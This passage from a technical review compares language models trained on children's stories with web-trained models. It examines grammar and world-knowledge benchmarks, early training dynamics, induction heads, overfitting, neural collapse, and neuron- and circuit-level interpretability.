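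Yam and Paek (2024), in *What Should Baby Models Read?*, also provide evidence about the cause. TinyStories and the BabyLM mixture are about equally easy by the Flesch reading ease formula (105.2 and 105.9), though two other formulas rate the mixture as slightly harder. Easy language is therefore probably not why the story-trained models score poorly. GPT-2 models trained on transcripts of human conversations with children did about as badly as those trained on TinyStories, so low scores don't require machine-written text. Narrowness is a more plausible explanation for the low scores with both corpora.

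Rankings of other corpora are less stable across model sizes. Yam and Paek's 20-million-parameter Llama model scored 2.8 points higher when trained on the BabyLM mixture than on old books from Project Gutenberg. The 360-million-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher with the books. A researcher who used the small model to choose between these corpora would have chosen the wrong one for the larger model, though each figure seems to come from a single run.

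### Words the stories never used

BLiMP's sentences mention casseroles, Lutherans and vaporizing glaciers, which are rare in stories for four-year-olds. A story-trained model's low score might therefore reflect unfamiliar words rather than a lack of grammar.

Minimal pairs reduce this problem, because an unfamiliar word usually appears in both sentences and makes both less probable. They don't remove it. To prefer "those oases" to "that oases", a model has to know that "oases" is plural. If it doesn't, it can only guess. Suppose a model gets 95% of pairs right when it knows the words and 50% when it doesn't. With a third of the pairs unfamiliar, its score would be

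⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 50% = 80%,

which is about what the story-trained model scored on the simplest determiner tests. The same score could also come from a model that knows every word and has learned the rule imperfectly.

Differences in word frequency can push a model's score on a grammar test below the 50% expected from guessing. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that a model scored 34% on a French translation of an additional set of BLiMP tests. In one of these tests, the correct sentence consistently contained a rarer word than the incorrect one, and the model chose the more frequent word regardless of grammar.

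Both 2024 entries used the challenge's official version of BLiMP, from which the organisers removed pairs with words that are rare or absent in their own 10-million-word corpus. This ensures that BabyLM-trained models have seen the remaining words, but story-trained models may not have. None of the three studies restricted BLiMP to words that occur in TinyStories, which would be the obvious control.

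In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) had GPT-4 write TinyDialogues, a corpus of conversations involving children aged 2 to 15, and trained GPT-2 on about 29 million words of it. They tested the model on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs designed for models of child-directed language. It scored 78.5%, compared with 78.2% for a model trained on Wikipedia and 82.9% for one trained on BabyLM. Because the scores were this close on a test suited to the model's vocabulary, unfamiliar words may account for a good part of the gap on BLiMP, though TinyDialogues includes conversations with teenagers and is more varied than TinyStories.

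The ranking also changed with the architecture. When Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words like LTG-BERT, the model trained on TinyDialogues scored 78.5% again, but no model trained on the other corpora reached 63%.

### General grammar or nearby words?

The story-trained model may have scored 62% because it learned some grammar that it can apply to new sentences, or because it relies on which words tend to occur near each other, which is enough for the easier tests. The individual tests support the first explanation for some phenomena and the second for others.

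The best evidence for general grammar comes from reflexive pronouns. To prefer "Katherine can't help herself" to "Katherine can't help himself", a model has to connect the pronoun with a name several words earlier. The 5-gram model was at chance on the two tests of this kind (44% and 52%) because the exact sequence rarely if ever appears in its training data. The 91-million-parameter story-trained model scored 79% and 85%. Stories about named boys and girls contain many examples of this agreement, and the model can evidently apply what it learned to sentences from outside the stories.

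Agreement between determiners and nouns gives similar evidence. Warstadt and colleagues compared sentences such as "Ron saw that man" with "Ron saw that nice man". Adding the adjective lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average, because a determiner and noun are much more common as a pair than with a particular adjective between them. The story-trained model's accuracy fell by only about 5 points, from 75% to 70%. It therefore can't be using only memorised runs of consecutive words, but it could be using something like Nguyen's wildcard rules, which would ignore the adjective.

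Subject–verb agreement supports the opposite reading. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. The story-trained model scored 40% on such sentences, and 37% when the misleading noun was in a relative clause ("The sisters who met Cheryl bake"). Without a misleading noun, it averaged about 62%. Unfamiliar words could pull a score down towards 50%, but they can't easily explain a score below that. The model seems to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. The BabyLM-trained model made this mistake less often, scoring 69% and 51% on the same two sentence types, and GPT-2 large scored 80% and 66%.

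The tests of "ever", which normally needs a negative or a question, show the same reliance on neighbouring words. The story-trained model always gave "had not ever lied" a higher probability than "had really ever lied". The 5-gram model was right 93% of the time, so the words "not ever" are nearly enough to identify the correct sentence. On the choice between "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin", the story-trained model was right 4% of the time and the 5-gram model 1%, presumably because both gave "Monica should" a much higher probability as a sentence opening. The BabyLM-trained model scored only 15% on this test, so the weakness isn't peculiar to story text. GPT-2 large scored 65%.

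High scores on single tests can also mislead. On a test that contrasts "Julia wasn't fun to talk to" with "Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to", the story-trained model scored 70% and the BabyLM-trained one 42%. On its counterpart, which contrasts "Rachel was apt to talk to Alicia" with "Rachel was exciting to talk to Alicia", the story-trained model scored 46% and the BabyLM-trained one 87%. A model that simply gave higher probability to "fun" and "exciting" would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Warstadt and colleagues give a similar warning about their filler–gap tests, where every model did well when the correct sentence contained "that" and much worse when it contained a question word.

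### World knowledge and comprehension

These studies usually test world knowledge with EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), which measures whether a model can match a short text to the situation it fits. For example, an item might say that Tom gave Anna a book, and the model should then assign a higher probability to "Anna has the book" than to "Tom has the book". Random guessing would again score 50%.

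EWoK is of little use for judging story text, because hardly any model of this size does better than guessing. In Yam and Paek's experiments, models scored between 49.6% and 51.2% whichever corpus they were trained on. *Right Tool, Right Job* reports similar results for a French model with 125 million parameters trained on 100 million words. Its scores stayed between 49.9% and 51.0% even after the researchers added relevant Wikipedia text or dictionary facts. With 2,200 items, guessing would usually score between 47.9% and 52.1%. TinyStories-33M did slightly better, at 54.0%, but this lead is too small to show much knowledge of the world.

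Paraskeva and colleagues tested comprehension by fine-tuning their models on seven language-understanding tasks from a collection called GLUE. Models trained on stories and models trained on BabyLM had nearly equal scores. At 91 million parameters, the averages were 69.1 for stories and 69.8 for BabyLM, and the largest gap at any size was about 2 points. The researchers take this as a sign that narrative text helps with understanding.

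That conclusion is doubtful, because fine-tuning teaches the models the tasks directly and can hide what they did or didn't learn from the stories. Velasco and Roque found that simplifying web text also made little difference after fine-tuning. Some tasks were also too hard for the models, so the scores couldn't show differences between the corpora. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, all the models scored between 32% and 35%, about what guessing would give.

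The later rounds of the challenge have added little direct evidence about stories. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks with 10 million words improved how the model hides words during training. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the 2026 evaluation still includes BLiMP and EWoK, along with a test of entity tracking (remembering which objects are where).

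*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), an entry in the challenge, reports on models trained on a different narrow corpus, dialogue, and then fine-tuned in several ways. The best of them scored 56.4% on BLiMP, against 72.2% for the challenge's baseline model. On entity tracking, the best dialogue model scored higher than the baseline, 36.0% to 28.1%. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats entity tracking as noisier than BLiMP, so this difference is less certain than the one on BLiMP.

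## How the two kinds of model learn over training

Researchers use story-trained models to study how a transformer learns, assuming that web-trained models go through the same stages. This seems right for the earliest stage, since both kinds of model begin by learning simple statistics about which words occur together. There is less evidence about later stages. Story-trained models are also usually trained on the same text several times, whereas web-trained models are trained on most of theirs about once, so late training may differ for that reason alone.

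### The statistics a transformer learns first

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas that predict a transformer's weights early in training from three statistics of its training text. The paper tests them on a small model trained on TinyStories and on Pythia-1.4B, a web-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters.

The formulas apply to transformers with attention but no MLPs. In these models, every main weight matrix is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The three statistics are tables of the same shape:

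- *Which token follows which.* The bigram table B has a high value for "red" and "truck", because "truck" often comes directly after "red".
- *Which tokens are interchangeable.* Two tokens get a high value if the same words tend to come directly before both. In TinyStories, "happy" goes with "sad", "excited" and "scared". This table is BᵀB, so it can be computed from the bigram table.
- *Which tokens share contexts.* The context table Φ has a high value if one token tends to appear anywhere earlier in a text that leads up to the other. In TinyStories, "fish" goes with "pond", "lake" and "boat".

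An entry of the bigram table is

B(i, j) = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/N,

where P(i) is the share of all tokens that are token i, P(j | i) is how often j comes next after i, and N is the vocabulary size. Suppose "red" makes up 0.1% of a corpus and "ball" follows it 20% of the time. The entry is then about 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The subtracted term is tiny and makes each row add up to zero.

#### How the weights grow

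If all the weights start at zero, the model gives every token the same probability. The first training step changes only the output matrix, which turns the model's internal vector into scores for the next token. The other matrices can't affect the scores while the output matrix is zero, so changing them would not reduce the loss. The value matrix, which determines what information an attention head passes on, starts to change at the second step. The attention weights, which determine which earlier tokens the head draws on, start to change at the third. After s steps with learning rate η (the size of each adjustment), the leading terms are

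output matrix ≈ s η B,

value matrix ≈ ½ s(s − 1) η² Φᵀ Bᵀ.

According to the first formula, the model begins by learning which token usually follows the current one. The second formula, for the value matrix, is easier to interpret after multiplying by the output matrix, as the model does, which gives a product proportional to ΦᵀBᵀB. Read from left to right, this product means that an earlier word such as "pond" raises the scores of words that tend to come later in such texts, such as "fish", and then of words that could replace "fish". The value matrix thus adds the general subject of the text to the prediction from the last word.

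The attention weights have a longer formula built from the same statistics. It gives a high value to an earlier token if that token is useful, on average, for predicting what comes after the current one. These weights grow very slowly at first. After five steps with η = 0.005, the factor in front of the statistics is 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrix and about 0.00000002 for the attention weights.

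Im and colleagues proved that the same formulas hold if the weights start at small random values, and that every layer has the same leading terms. Differences between layers only develop later.

#### The test on stories

For the TinyStories test, Im and colleagues kept the 3,000 most common words and trained a three-layer model on 65,536 story excerpts. They compared its weights with the formulas using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes over the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 for every matrix after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

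This agreement lasted much longer than the theorem guarantees. For three layers and 200-token sequences, the theorem's bounds cover about five steps at the lower learning rate and less than one step at the higher rate. The experiment ran for 3,200 steps (32 per pass).

Despite the number of passes, the model had learned very little. Its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35 nats in the run with the higher learning rate. A model that gives all 3,000 words the same probability has a loss of about 8.00 (ln 3,000 = 8.01), and a loss of 5.35 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% for the true word. Even allowing for the different tokens, 5.35 is so much higher than the 1.11 of Nguyen's story-trained model that this model was clearly far from writing a coherent story.

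Im and colleagues also removed the predicted part of one matrix at a time from this model to see how much each one mattered:

| Predicted part removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| Attention weights, one layer | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value matrix, one layer | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

The formula for the attention weights was accurate, but removing its contribution from a layer raised the loss by at most 0.012 nats. The model relied on which word follows which and on a rough average of the earlier text. Most of the interesting circuits in a trained transformer select particular earlier words, but this model hardly did so.

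#### The test on a web-trained model

Pythia-1.4B has MLPs and many attention heads in each layer, so Im and colleagues couldn't compare its weights with the formulas directly. Instead, they gave the model one token at a time and recorded its internal vector for that token at each layer. They used statistics from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, to check whether the tokens with similar vectors were the ones the formulas predicted. They repeated this for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training.

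Early in training, the agreement was very strong for the vectors in every layer and for the attention weights in every layer but the first. It then faded gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Attention heads in the middle of the network specialised sooner than those near the start or end. Statistics from FineWeb gave very similar results.

This is a less direct test than the one on stories, because a model in normal use almost never sees a token without context. Nguyen trained one transformer on TinyStories in the usual way and another that could use only the current token. Given a single token, the usual transformer's predictions were much further from the bigram counts than the other's. Im and colleagues also didn't compare Pythia with statistics from children's stories. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement depends on using statistics from the right kind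 of text, since "the" comes before nouns in any English corpus.

Even so, the result is good evidence that the form of the law carries over. In both models, the early weights or vectors resemble the same combinations of the same three tables. The numbers in the tables do not carry over, because they are counted from each model's own corpus. In TinyStories "fish" goes with "pond", whereas on the web it might go with "recipe" or "licence". Predicting what a web-trained model associates with "fish" would therefore require new counts from web text.

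### From short patterns to longer ones

The formulas describe weights, but the model's predictions show a similar progression. Nguyen followed a story-trained model with 160 million parameters through training and measured how far its predictions were from those of the closest of his n-gram rules. He did this separately for rules limited to one token of context, two tokens, and so on up to seven.

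At first the predictions moved closer to the rules at every limit, as the model's random output acquired some structure. Later they moved away from the rules with limits of up to four tokens, but they kept moving closer to those with limits of six and seven tokens until the end of training. The model therefore fits short rules first and longer ones later, which Nguyen compares to a curriculum that goes from easy to hard material.

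Choosing the closest rule after seeing the prediction is less of a problem here than for the headline match of 79%. The same rules were available at every checkpoint, so the number of rules can't explain why short rules described the predictions less well over training while long rules described them better. For every limit above one token, the closest rule also became better at predicting the story's actual next word, which makes it less likely that the model was only drifting towards odd patterns that happened to be in the rule set.

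Nguyen repeated other experiments on Wikipedia, including the final match with the rules, but doesn't seem to have repeated this one. Indirect evidence suggests that web-trained models learn in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports an early correlation with n-gram probabilities, and Pythia-1.4B's strong early agreement is with statistics that depend heavily on pairs of neighbouring words. The order therefore probably carries over, but neither result shows when a web-trained model moves from three-token patterns to six-token ones, so there is no basis for transferring the timing.

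### When induction heads form

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "Roxy" (two tokens, "R" and "oxy") has appeared in a text and "R" appears again, the head finds the earlier "R" and raises the probability of "oxy". The head can do this even for a name that never occurred in training, which a table of n-gram counts can't do.

Induction heads interest researchers partly because they seem to appear in a distinct stage of training. Im and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022) for the finding that the heads emerge early and persist to the end of training. The theory Im and colleagues propose suggests that the heads form after the stage it describes. In the usual mechanism, a head in one layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in a later layer then searches for a match. The two layers must therefore do different jobs, but the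 theory's leading terms are identical in all layers. The test on Pythia-1.4B could not have detected the heads either, because it used single tokens as input, which contain nothing to repeat.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports a similar order for web-trained models. In the Pythia family, groups of similar words become visible in the model's internal vectors between training steps 32 and 64. Abrahao places this at about the time models learn simple word statistics, and before induction heads appear, but leaves the exact relative timing to later work.

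In both accounts, models learn word statistics before they form induction heads, as one would expect if the order is a property of transformers rather than of a particular corpus. However, neither Im and colleagues nor Abrahao measured when the heads form in a story-trained model. One could do so by giving every checkpoint a random sequence of tokens twice and measuring how much the loss falls the second time. Random sequences have no familiar phrases, so the test would be equally fair to story-trained and web-trained models.

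### Repeated passes and overfitting

One pass over the 480 million tokens of TinyStories took Nguyen's models only about 1,800 steps, and the learning rate didn't reach its full value until step 1,000. This is one reason he trained most of his models for four passes. Repeating the data lowered the 160-million-parameter model's loss on held-out stories from 1.43 nats in a one-pass run to about 1.11 in a four-pass run.

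Web-trained models train on much more text than story-trained ones. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M trained on about 300 billion tokens, just under one pass over the Pile, a large and varied text collection.

| | Nguyen's story-trained model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 160 million | 160 million |
| Tokens in one pass | 480 million | about 300 billion |
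| Passes | 4 | just under 1 |
| Tokens in one pass, per parameter | 3 | about 1,900 |

Training for nearly a single pass still repeats some text. Deduplicating the Pile removes nearly a third of its tokens, leaving 207 billion. But a web-trained model gets new text until the end of training, while a story-trained model gets none after the first pass.

With enough passes over the training text, a model starts to overfit, meaning its loss keeps falling on that text but rises on held-out text. Nguyen observed this at around four passes in a story-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters, and continued training to ten passes.

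He also measured the model's loss when it could see only the last one to seven tokens. With two or more tokens, the losses on training stories and on held-out stories stayed close together, and both eventually rose. So the model became worse at predicting from short contexts even on stories it had seen up to ten times. Nguyen attributes this to overfitting, in which the model uses its capacity to memorise whole contexts and loses some of what it had learned about shorter ones. He suggests a check that needs no held-out text, which is to measure the loss on short excerpts from the training text and stop training when it starts to rise.

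Late checkpoints of story-trained models are risky evidence about web-trained ones, because a finding from the tenth pass may be about memorising a fixed set of stories, which a web-trained model of similar size has little chance to do. Model size also affects how many passes it takes for this to begin. Four passes were fine for the model with 160 million parameters, but the one with 1.4 billion began to overfit at about that point. Comparing small and large story-trained models after the same number of passes can therefore mix an effect of size with an effect of overfitting.

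### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that researchers first found in image classifiers whose training continued long after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images. In the last layer, the network represents every image as a vector. As training continues, the vectors for images of the same class, such as dogs, move towards their average. The averages for different classes become equally long and equally far apart. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average, and choosing the class whose average is nearest to an image's vector gives the same answer as the classifier.

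Predicting the next token is also a kind of classification, in which each token is a class and the items are all the contexts that come before it. But the usual conditions for neural collapse don't hold. *Linguistic Collapse*, by Wu and Papyan, lists four differences, with figures from TinyStories:

- There are 29,233 token classes, while the models' vectors have at most 1,024 dimensions. At most 1,025 averages could be equally far apart in the required arrangement.
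- Some tokens are far more common than others. The average token has about 16,000 examples, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
- Identical contexts have different continuations. For example, a comma follows the opening "Once upon a time" in only about three-quarters of cases.
- Developers stop training long before a language model predicts every token correctly, which the ambiguous contexts make impossible anyway.

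#### Story-trained models

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories for one, three or ten passes to see whether the models still moved towards neural collapse as size and training increased. To hold model size constant, they also trained one architecture 21 times with the data in different orders, and checked whether the runs with lower loss were closer to collapse. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in loss associated with each property across these 21 runs, and p is the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance.

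| Property | With more size and training | R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for one token lie close to their average | Stronger | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Averages are equally long | Stronger | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Averages have equal angles between them | Mixed | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Averages are spread evenly in all directions | Stronger | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Output weights line up with the averages | No clear trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
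| The nearest average gives the model's prediction | Stronger | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Larger and longer-trained models came closer to neural collapse in several respects, although none reached it. There is good evidence that the even spread and the nearest average are linked to loss independently of model size. The evidence is weak for the first property in the table, because a p-value of 0.049 isn't surprising when researchers test seven measures. The seventh measure, how uniformly the output weights line up with the averages, improved with size but did not correlate with loss across the 21 runs (R² = 0.00004). Its relation to loss in the main experiment may therefore have been just a side effect of model size.

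#### Web-trained models

Abrahao examined 14 web-trained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that larger models were not consistently closer to neural collapse. Variation among vectors for the same next token made up 82.5% of the total in the smallest Pythia model and 88.5% in the largest. In an image classifier undergoing neural collapse, this share would approach zero.

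Part of the disagreement may come from the way the researchers measured variation. A standard measure for two classes is

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2D²),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances within the two classes and D is the distance between their averages. Wu and Papyan divided this by D² once more, to give greater weight to tokens that are easy to confuse. The extra division makes the result depend on the length of the vectors. If every vector doubles in length, all the variances and D² become four times as large. The standard measure stays the same, but the modified one falls to a quarter of its value, even though the arrangement of the vectors hasn't changed.

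Wu and Papyan also found that the averages grew longer in wider models and with more training. Longer vectors could therefore explain some of the apparent collapse. Abrahao reports that what looks like the same modification produced a false hundredfold trend with model size in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. This problem doesn't affect the results on even spread or on the nearest average, because doubling all the vectors leaves both unchanged.

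Abrahao raises a separate objection to using the average angle between classes as evidence of collapse. Researchers normally subtract the overall average from the class averages before they compare angles, so the resulting vectors add up to zero. If K such vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs must be −1/(K − 1), whatever the model has learned. For the 29,233 tokens in TinyStories, this is almost zero. The low average that Wu and Papyan found in larger models (about 0.001) is therefore weak evidence of collapse.

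Abrahao argues that the model needs the remaining variation to store information about the context. To choose between "he" and "she", for example, the vector has to reflect who the sentence is about. Abrahao proved a version of this for categories of two tokens. A broader prediction is that the averages for different tokens should be more spread out in categories where context matters more for choosing the right token. Abrahao tested this on four of the models, and it held in all 16 combinations of model and way of forming categories. If this explanation is right, the amount of variation depends on how informative the contexts in a corpus are, so a figure measured on TinyStories would not apply to web text, even if the general pattern did.

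#### Changes during training

The saved checkpoints of web-trained models show a more complicated pattern than steady collapse. Abrahao sorted tokens into ten groups by the similarity of their vectors and measured how much of the total variation came from differences between groups. In the Pythia models, the share was about 3% for the first 16 steps. It peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6% by steps 4,000 to 32,000. It later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout.

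To test whether this was specific to Pythia, Abrahao set four criteria in advance and applied them to OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The results met three of them. The share was 20% after about a billion tokens, 8% after 21 billion, 12% after 1.3 trillion and 11% at the end of training.

Ten passes over TinyStories total fewer than 5 billion tokens, while the share in the Pythia models reached its low point only after 8 billion to 67 billion tokens. Training for the story-trained models in *Linguistic Collapse* may therefore have ended before a similar reversal could appear, though the batch sizes and measures differ too much to compare the two timelines exactly. Applying Abrahao's measure to checkpoints of a story-trained model would be a better comparison.

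A much simpler experiment led to a prediction that the web-trained models contradict. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, the input was an identification number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, and the model had to name the combination, such as "red circle". Early in training, the vectors for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares, although nothing in the labels indicated that red circles and red squares share a colour. With enough training, larger models lost most of this structure and moved towards the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse.

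Web-trained models also form groups early and then partly lose them, but in most of the Pythia models and in OLMo-2 the groups partly come back. The amount of repetition in training is a plausible reason for the difference. Zhao and colleagues' simplest language had only 800 training examples. The groups were clear after 30 passes through those examples, and the symmetrical arrangement appeared after 10,000 passes.

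## Features and circuits inside the two kinds of model

No published study seems to have directly tested whether findings about the inside of story-trained models hold for web-trained ones. Such a test would match neurons, features or circuits between a story-trained and a web-trained model of the same size. Separate studies suggest that both kinds of model contain some of the same broad types of component, such as attention heads that retrieve an earlier word. Individual neurons are much less likely to have a close match in the other kind of model, but few neurons match even between two web-trained models that differ only in their random starting weights.

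### How researchers find features and circuits

A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as the past tense or a character's name. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. To interpret one, a researcher runs the model on some text, lists the tokens that activate the neuron most, and looks for what they have in common. This often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several.

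A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the vector x from one layer of the model, computes a much longer list of feature activations h, and reconstructs the vector from them:

h = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = W′h.

Here σ is a function that sets many activations to zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all of h at zero, so only a few features describe any one token. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, whose vectors have only 512 values.

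To find a circuit, researchers remove components, for example by setting their output to zero, and measure how much the model's performance on some task falls. A good circuit should reproduce the behaviour on its own, and removing it should make the behaviour disappear. Testing every component separately takes too long in a large model, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects, and call these estimates attribution scores.

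### What counts as the same component

Researchers can compare a component in one model with a component in another in several ways:

- *Similar activations.* Both respond to the same tokens when the two models read the same text.
- *Similar effect when removed.* Both models lose the same ability without it.
- *Similar wiring.* Both receive information from, and pass it to, the same kinds of component. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it.

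Two models can also produce the same output without sharing any components. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways in which models can be alike. They can produce the same output, use the same steps, hold the same information, or have individual parts with the same specialised job. A grammar test such as BLiMP shows only whether models produce the same output.

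Gurnee and colleagues measured similar activations with the Pearson correlation. For neurons with activations u and v on the same tokens, this is

ρ = E[(u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ)] / (σᵤσᵥ),

where μ is a neuron's average activation and σ its standard deviation. For each neuron in one model, they found the best match in another. A neuron has thousands of possible partners, so the best of them may correlate quite well without doing the same job. To allow for this, they also looked for the best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted its correlation. If the best real match is 0.80 and the best random mixture is 0.25, the excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its average excess over the other models was above 0.5, though they say that no threshold is principled.

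A fair comparison of story-trained and web-trained models would need to run both on children's stories and web pages. A web-trained neuron that responds to medical writing would be almost inactive on the stories, so its correlations there would be uninformative. Web pages would be unfamiliar to the story-trained model, and small models handle unfamiliar text badly. The models also need the same tokenizer, because the method compares activations token by token.

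### Heads and neurons in the 2023 TinyStories models

Eldan and Li visualised attention in a one-layer story-trained model with 16 heads, using a story in which Tom helps Lucy look for her lost banana in the park. Some heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back, and that distance varied between heads. Other heads attended according to meaning. In one of these, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", in another they attended to "park", and in a third most words attended to the names "Tom" and "Lucy". Eldan and Li suggest that the fixed-distance heads help produce words like "the" and "and", while the others help produce the story's main nouns and names.

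This division of labour is plausible, but attention patterns don't show what a head contributes to the output. In the "banana" head, the word "the" in "the park" attended to "banana", yet the model still wrote "park". Eldan and Li didn't remove any heads to check what they do.

Eldan and Li also examined neurons in a model with 1 million parameters, using about 8,000 tokens from 20 stories. One neuron responded most to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, another to verbs for the main action, and a third to adjectives. The neuron with the largest activations responded to the first mention of the main character, as in "a girl named Amy". Except for this last one, they picked the neurons by position, not because they were easy to interpret.

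The comparison with GPT2-XL, where neither of two neurons had an apparent role, was less fair than it looks. Eldan and Li ran GPT2-XL on the same 20 children's stories. A neuron that responds to legal documents or computer code would have no good examples there, and its strongest activations would look arbitrary. Most of the neurons from the story-trained model also came from its second-to-last layer, while those from GPT2-XL came from around layer 12 of 48.

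### The Sparse Transformer

A more systematic study of neurons in story-trained models gives a less favourable picture of ordinary neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models with a width of 256 on TinyStories. Each MLP in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but at each token all except the eight with the largest activations output zero. This was meant to force each neuron to specialise.

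To measure how readable the neurons were, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe what activated each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, they then gave it 20 new pieces of text and asked it to predict from the description alone which ten activated the neuron. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model, all trained on TinyStories | Neurons per layer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
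| Dense, narrow MLP | 256 | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The dense models are ordinary transformers in which every neuron can be active. Descriptions of their neurons were only 6 to 17 points better than guessing, so training on simple stories doesn't by itself make most neurons readable. Eldan and Li may have found neurons more readable because they looked only at the strongest activations of a few neurons, while GPT-4o-mini also had to predict weaker ones. The study has no score for a web-trained model, so it doesn't show whether web text makes neurons harder to read.

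Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a specific concept for each. One neuron responds to verbs of planning such as "brainstorm", one to loud noises, and one to the moral at the end of a story. The researchers say that the neurons specialise in surface syntax, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies.

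#### An eleven-neuron circuit

The sparse model also has small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them one at a time, keeping the most promising combinations. With only 11 neurons on, the model still gave "eat" about 93%. With those 11 off and the rest on, the probability fell to about 20%.

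Some of the 11 neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others respond to hunger or to a named character, and neurons in later layers raise the probability of "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

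Most of the model's 40,960 neurons were off, so the circuit's eleven came from a much smaller set. If each of the prompt's ten words is one token, at most 400 neuron activations were available (ten tokens, five layers, and eight active neurons per layer for each token). The circuit also leaves all the attention heads in place, so it doesn't explain how information about "hungry" reached the end of the sentence. Each circuit explains one prediction, and another sentence about a hungry character might use different neurons.

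#### Superposition in story-trained models

Korznikov and colleagues used the sparse model to study why ordinary neurons are hard to interpret. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron mostly corresponded to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

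Superposition is the standard explanation for why neurons in web-trained models are hard to interpret, and this experiment shows it arising when the only text is children's stories. The pattern therefore probably holds in web-trained models too, but the figure of 150 can't be applied to them because it depends on how much the researchers chose to compress the layer.

### Corpus quirks in the weights

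Story-trained models also contain features that belong only to their corpus. Finke and colleagues compared two one-layer models with 8 million parameters each, one trained on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories. They gave both models bilinear MLPs, whose weights are easier to read than those of ordinary ones. An ordinary MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, so the effect of a weight depends on the input. A bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums instead:

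MLP(x) = W[(Ax) ⊙ (Bx)],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying this out gives a fixed weight for each combination of two input tokens and an output token. A large weight for "three", "little" and "pigs", for example, means that the first two words together raise the score of the third. Without attention, the current token can only combine with itself, which leaves a table with one weight for each pair of current and next token. This table has about 10 million entries, and researchers can read it without running the model on any text.

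Most of the entries follow a bell curve, but some are far larger. In both models, many of these outliers join the pieces of a split word, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model had more outliers that join two whole words. Its strongest outlier linked the start-of-text marker to "once", the first word of the stock opening "once upon a time", and the link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. Another 6% to 10% of its outliers involved stray characters left by encoding errors in the TinyStories files.

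The two models have the same architecture, so the differences probably come from the text. These differences show that even small flaws in a corpus can end up among a model's largest weights. A researcher who looked only at the largest weights of a TinyStories model would partly be studying the stock openings and file errors in its training stories. However, the method leaves out attention, and a large weight doesn't necessarily matter much for the loss. For example, a stray character that appears in one story in a thousand can have a large weight but almost no effect on the average loss.

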